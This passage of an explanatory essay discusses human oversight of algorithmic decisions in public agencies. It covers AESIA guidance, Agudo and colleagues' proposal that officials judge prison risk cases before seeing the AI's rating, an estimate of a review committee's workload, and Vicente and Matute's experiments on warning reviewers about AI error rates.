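The guide also leaves the order of an ordinary review unchanged. AESIA recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses, and in its aid example the system proposes an amount before the official validates it. In the experiments, participants did worse with this AI-first order when the AI was wrong. The guide recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final action, but those records would not show what the official would have decided without the proposal.

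Under Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", a government agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it and show that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency would then submit the justification and the evidence for public review and approval. This would shift the burden of proof about whether reviewers can catch errors from critics to the agency.

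That standard could be too strict if regulators applied it only to software. Agencies seldom have to prove that officials make good decisions alone, and a tool with an imperfect reviewer might still do better than an unaided official. A fair trial would compare both arrangements on the same cases, including cases where the tool is wrong. This would take more work than a forced-error exercise, but it would be reasonable to expect it of an agency that plans to score thousands of people.

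The right measure for the trial depends on why the human is there. Azuaje and Viollier Bonvin (2025) examine the different justifications for human intervention in Chilean and EU rules on data protection, AI and platform work. If the reviewer's job is to catch errors, an agency can count the ones that get through. If the purpose is to let applicants explain their circumstances to someone with the power to act on them, the error count is only part of what the agency should measure, because an official might listen carefully to every applicant and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

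## How Agudo would redesign the review

Before an agency decides how people should review an algorithm, Agudo and colleagues want it to ask whether to automate the decision at all. The agency should consider whether the software is far more accurate than people, and whether accuracy is all that matters. A court's decision also has to be fair, ethical and open to correction, and Agudo and colleagues think automated systems are inappropriate for such decisions.

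Agudo Díaz and Liberal are stricter than the 2024 paper. They write that final decisions must always rest with human beings and make no exception for software that outperforms people, while the 2024 paper leaves room for one, at least in principle. The difference hardly matters for a prison, where both texts would keep a person in charge, but it would matter for a task that software did much better than people and that raised few questions of fairness.

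### The person first, the machine second

If the agency still wants the software's help, Agudo and colleagues would reverse the usual order. A prison official would read the inmate's file and record a rating. The AI would give its assessment only after that, as a second opinion that could alert the official to a possible mistake. If the two disagreed, an outside auditor or a committee would examine the case and make the final decision.

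They cite Ben Green's point that people find it harder to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate than to make a prediction themselves. Under this scheme the official makes the prediction, which is the easier job, and the software checks it.

Earlier research gave them some reason to expect that judging first would help. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and co-authors, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less often than those who saw it first, though it still misled some of them. Buçinca and co-authors suggest that committing to an answer acts as a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking and makes people analyse the problem.

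Green and Chen reported something similar in 2019. Their participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then made another. They did better than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it.

In the first of the 2024 experiments, however, much of the benefit of judging first was gone by the final verdict. This is compatible with Green and Chen's finding, because their comparison includes cases where the algorithm was right and could improve a poor guess. But changing the order isn't enough when the AI is wrong, so Agudo and colleagues add a third party.

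Agudo and her coauthors don't specify which of the official's answers should send a case to the committee. It would have to be the first one, recorded so that the official can't alter it. Otherwise an official could see the AI's rating, change their answer to match, and remove the disagreement before anyone else knew about it.

The committee could be anchored too, since its file would include the two verdicts. Its members could read the evidence first, but that would take longer. Neither experiment included a third party, so neither tested the full scheme.

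### What the committee would have to handle

The results of the first experiment allow a rough estimate of the committee's workload. Suppose an agency has 300 cases and the AI is wrong in 100 of them, the same proportion as in the experiment. Suppose also that officials are as accurate as the judgement-first group was before it saw the AI's assessment. Every case where the official's first verdict differs from the AI's goes to the committee. Since the AI answers only "high" or "low", an official who answers "medium" counts as disagreeing.

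When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the group had the right verdict, so at least 66 of the 100 errors would reach the committee. Some of the other 34 would too, because some of those officials would have answered "medium".

For the 200 cases that the AI gets right, the experiment gives only the share of people who were right on both such cases, 35.1%. If the two answers were independent, the share who were right on a single case would be the square root of that, about 59%. Officials would then disagree with the AI in the other 41%, or about 82 cases.

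| | AI wrong (100 cases) | AI right (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the committee | At least 66 | About 82 |
| Official and AI agree | At most 34, all wrong | About 118, all right |

The committee would receive about 148 cases, roughly half the total, and possibly more. The least certain part of this estimate is the figure of 82, which could be anywhere from about 65 to 130, depending on how the two answers were related. If people who were right once tended to be right again, the accuracy for a single case would be lower and more cases would go to the committee.

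In each of the 82 cases, the AI's second opinion would have exposed a real mistake by the official. If the committee always decided correctly, at least 266 of the 300 cases would end with the right verdict, including at least 66 of the 100 with an AI error. In the experiment, only 34% of the AI-first group corrected the error at the confirm-or-modify step. A real committee would do worse than one that was always right, though nobody can say by how much.

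The scheme can't catch errors that the official and the AI share. Up to 34 people could receive a wrong rating that nobody looked at again because the two verdicts matched. An agency could find some of these errors by also sending the committee a random sample of cases where the official and the AI agreed.

Few agencies could run a committee that rereads half their files. The share might be smaller with trained officials, but prison files are probably more ambiguous than the experiment's testimonies. An agency could cut the workload by ignoring "medium" answers, but the committee would then miss the cases in which an unsure official had good reason to doubt the AI.

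### When the software is better than the reviewer

The scheme looks much worse if the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong in only 3 of the 300 cases, while the officials are no better than before. The committee would receive about two of the AI's errors, along with about 121 cases in which the AI was right. If the committee corrected both errors but wrongly overruled the AI in three of the 121 cases, it would do more harm than good. The officials would also have spent their time making 300 judgements that were worse overall than the AI's.

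Agudo and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the kind of decision. They measured accuracy in their experiments, but they don't think it should be the only measure in court. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), likewise links the form of human intervention to a system's context and level of risk.

This is a good answer to anyone who would automate a decision because a system scores well on accuracy. A defendant who thinks a rating is unfair needs someone who can hear the complaint and change the outcome. But it doesn't show that a person should judge every case first. Officials bring their own prejudices to a first judgement, and a more accurate system that kept fewer harmless people in prison would be fairer in at least that respect. An agency could use such a system and let people appeal to a person, who could correct its decisions at a much lower cost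 than having someone judge every case.

Appeals might not be enough. Agudo Díaz and Liberal write that people assessed by RisCanvi, or by VioGén, which predicts whether a woman will suffer further violence from her partner, often don't know that the system exists. Because people can't appeal against a rating they don't know about, an agency that relied on appeals would at least have to tell them about the rating and explain how to challenge it.

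The objection also assumes that the software is clearly better than the reviewer, but some institutions buy it for other reasons. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, point out that organisations also adopt AI to make more decisions in less time, reduce the effects of fatigue or employ fewer people. Human-first review may well improve decisions there, but it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An agency that bought a risk tool to get through its backlog would have little reason to adopt the scheme unless a regulator or court required it.

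### Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Agudo and colleagues also want agencies to tell reviewers how often the system is wrong, and to give them the skill, time and incentives to disagree with it. Telling reviewers the error rate takes little effort and would fit into almost any procedure. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments to test how well this works.

Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted tissue samples for a made-up disease, according to whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

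In the first experiment, some of the 175 students heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some heard that 80% were correct, and the rest heard nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table gives the share of mistakes that participants made on the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

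| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning seemed to work well in the second experiment, but the same wording had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Even people who had read it made eight times as many mistakes as people without AI. The task was so easy that a reviewer working alone would nearly always have been right.

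Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy. The pattern in the first experiment fits this conclusion, but the difference between people told "20% wrong" and people told "80% correct" was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

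They also conclude from the third experiment that a warning helps people overcome the AI's influence once the AI is removed. Without the AI, the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

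Reviewers may need to know where an AI fails more than how often it fails. When Vicente and Matute asked participants in the first experiment how often the AI had been wrong, the group that had been told nothing gave the best estimate, 22% on average, against a true rate of about 17%. Yet that group had made the most mistakes. A reviewer can know that one recommendation in six is wrong without knowing which one. A warning such as "it is unreliable when the two colours are close" might have helped more, but none of the groups received one.

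Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and co-authors in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning that it might be biased. In Vicente and Matute's own first experiment, the warning did not lead people to reject good advice, but the task was easy enough that they could see for themselves when the advice was good. Explanations of the AI's reasoning, another popular remedy, have a mixed record. In a 2024 meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute also cite, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

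The mistakes people made after the AI was turned off are also a problem for the human-first scheme. An official's first judgement is a useful check only if it is independent of the AI's. In the third experiment, people who worked with the AI without a warning picked up its bias after 60 recommendations. Working alone afterwards, they misjudged 24% of the relevant samples, while people who had never used the AI misjudged 6%.

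Prison officials might see thousands of cases. Before the AI gave its assessment, they could come to judge files as it would, and fewer and fewer of its errors would then reach the committee. The 2024 experiments couldn't reveal this, because participants judged at most nine cases and the AI's errors followed no pattern they could learn. The agency might mistake the growing agreement for a sign that the officials and the software were both getting better.

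### Auditing people and software together

Agudo and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how people and the system work together. They say audits usually focus on the algorithm's technical performance and ignore practical details such as when the official sees its output, whether they give an explicit judgement, and whether anyone has told them its error rate.

Human-first review would make this kind of audit easier. For each case, the agency would have a record of the official's first judgement, the AI's assessment and the final decision. An auditor could count how often officials moved towards the AI's answer after seeing it, which is impossible when the only record is a click on "confirm". To find out whether those changes were mistakes, the auditor would still need cases with known answers, such as the deliberate errors that AESIA recommends for training. To detect a slow drift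 towards the AI's way of judging, officials who had never used the AI would have to assess the same files.

The book uses smart speakers as its example of designing for user control. They listen by default so that they can recognise the words that activate them. Makers say the devices record only direct commands, but Agudo Díaz and Liberal point to repeated complaints that they have captured more. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay 23.4 million euros after US authorities accused it of keeping children's voice and location data for years and denying parents the right to delete it.

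Sebastian, a 2021 Bikolabs prototype, cuts a Google Home speaker's power on a spoken command. Its makers called it the assistant in charge of the other assistants. The control is reliable because it doesn't depend on Google's software or on a promise in a privacy policy. But the speaker keeps listening until somebody remembers to give the command, and Sebastian has to listen for that command too.

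Agudo Díaz and Liberal don't believe better design will solve the wider problem. They argue that the technology industry moves too fast, and values efficiency too highly, for designers to foresee the harm their products may do and to put people first. They write that they would like to offer a clear proposal, but that doing so would be part of the fantasy of automation. They ask instead for a public debate about which decisions to automate.

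That pessimism is easier to accept for consumer products than for prisons. A household has to take the speaker as Google sells it or build something like Sebastian, but a government that commissions a risk tool can require in the contract that the rating stay hidden until the official has recorded a judgement.
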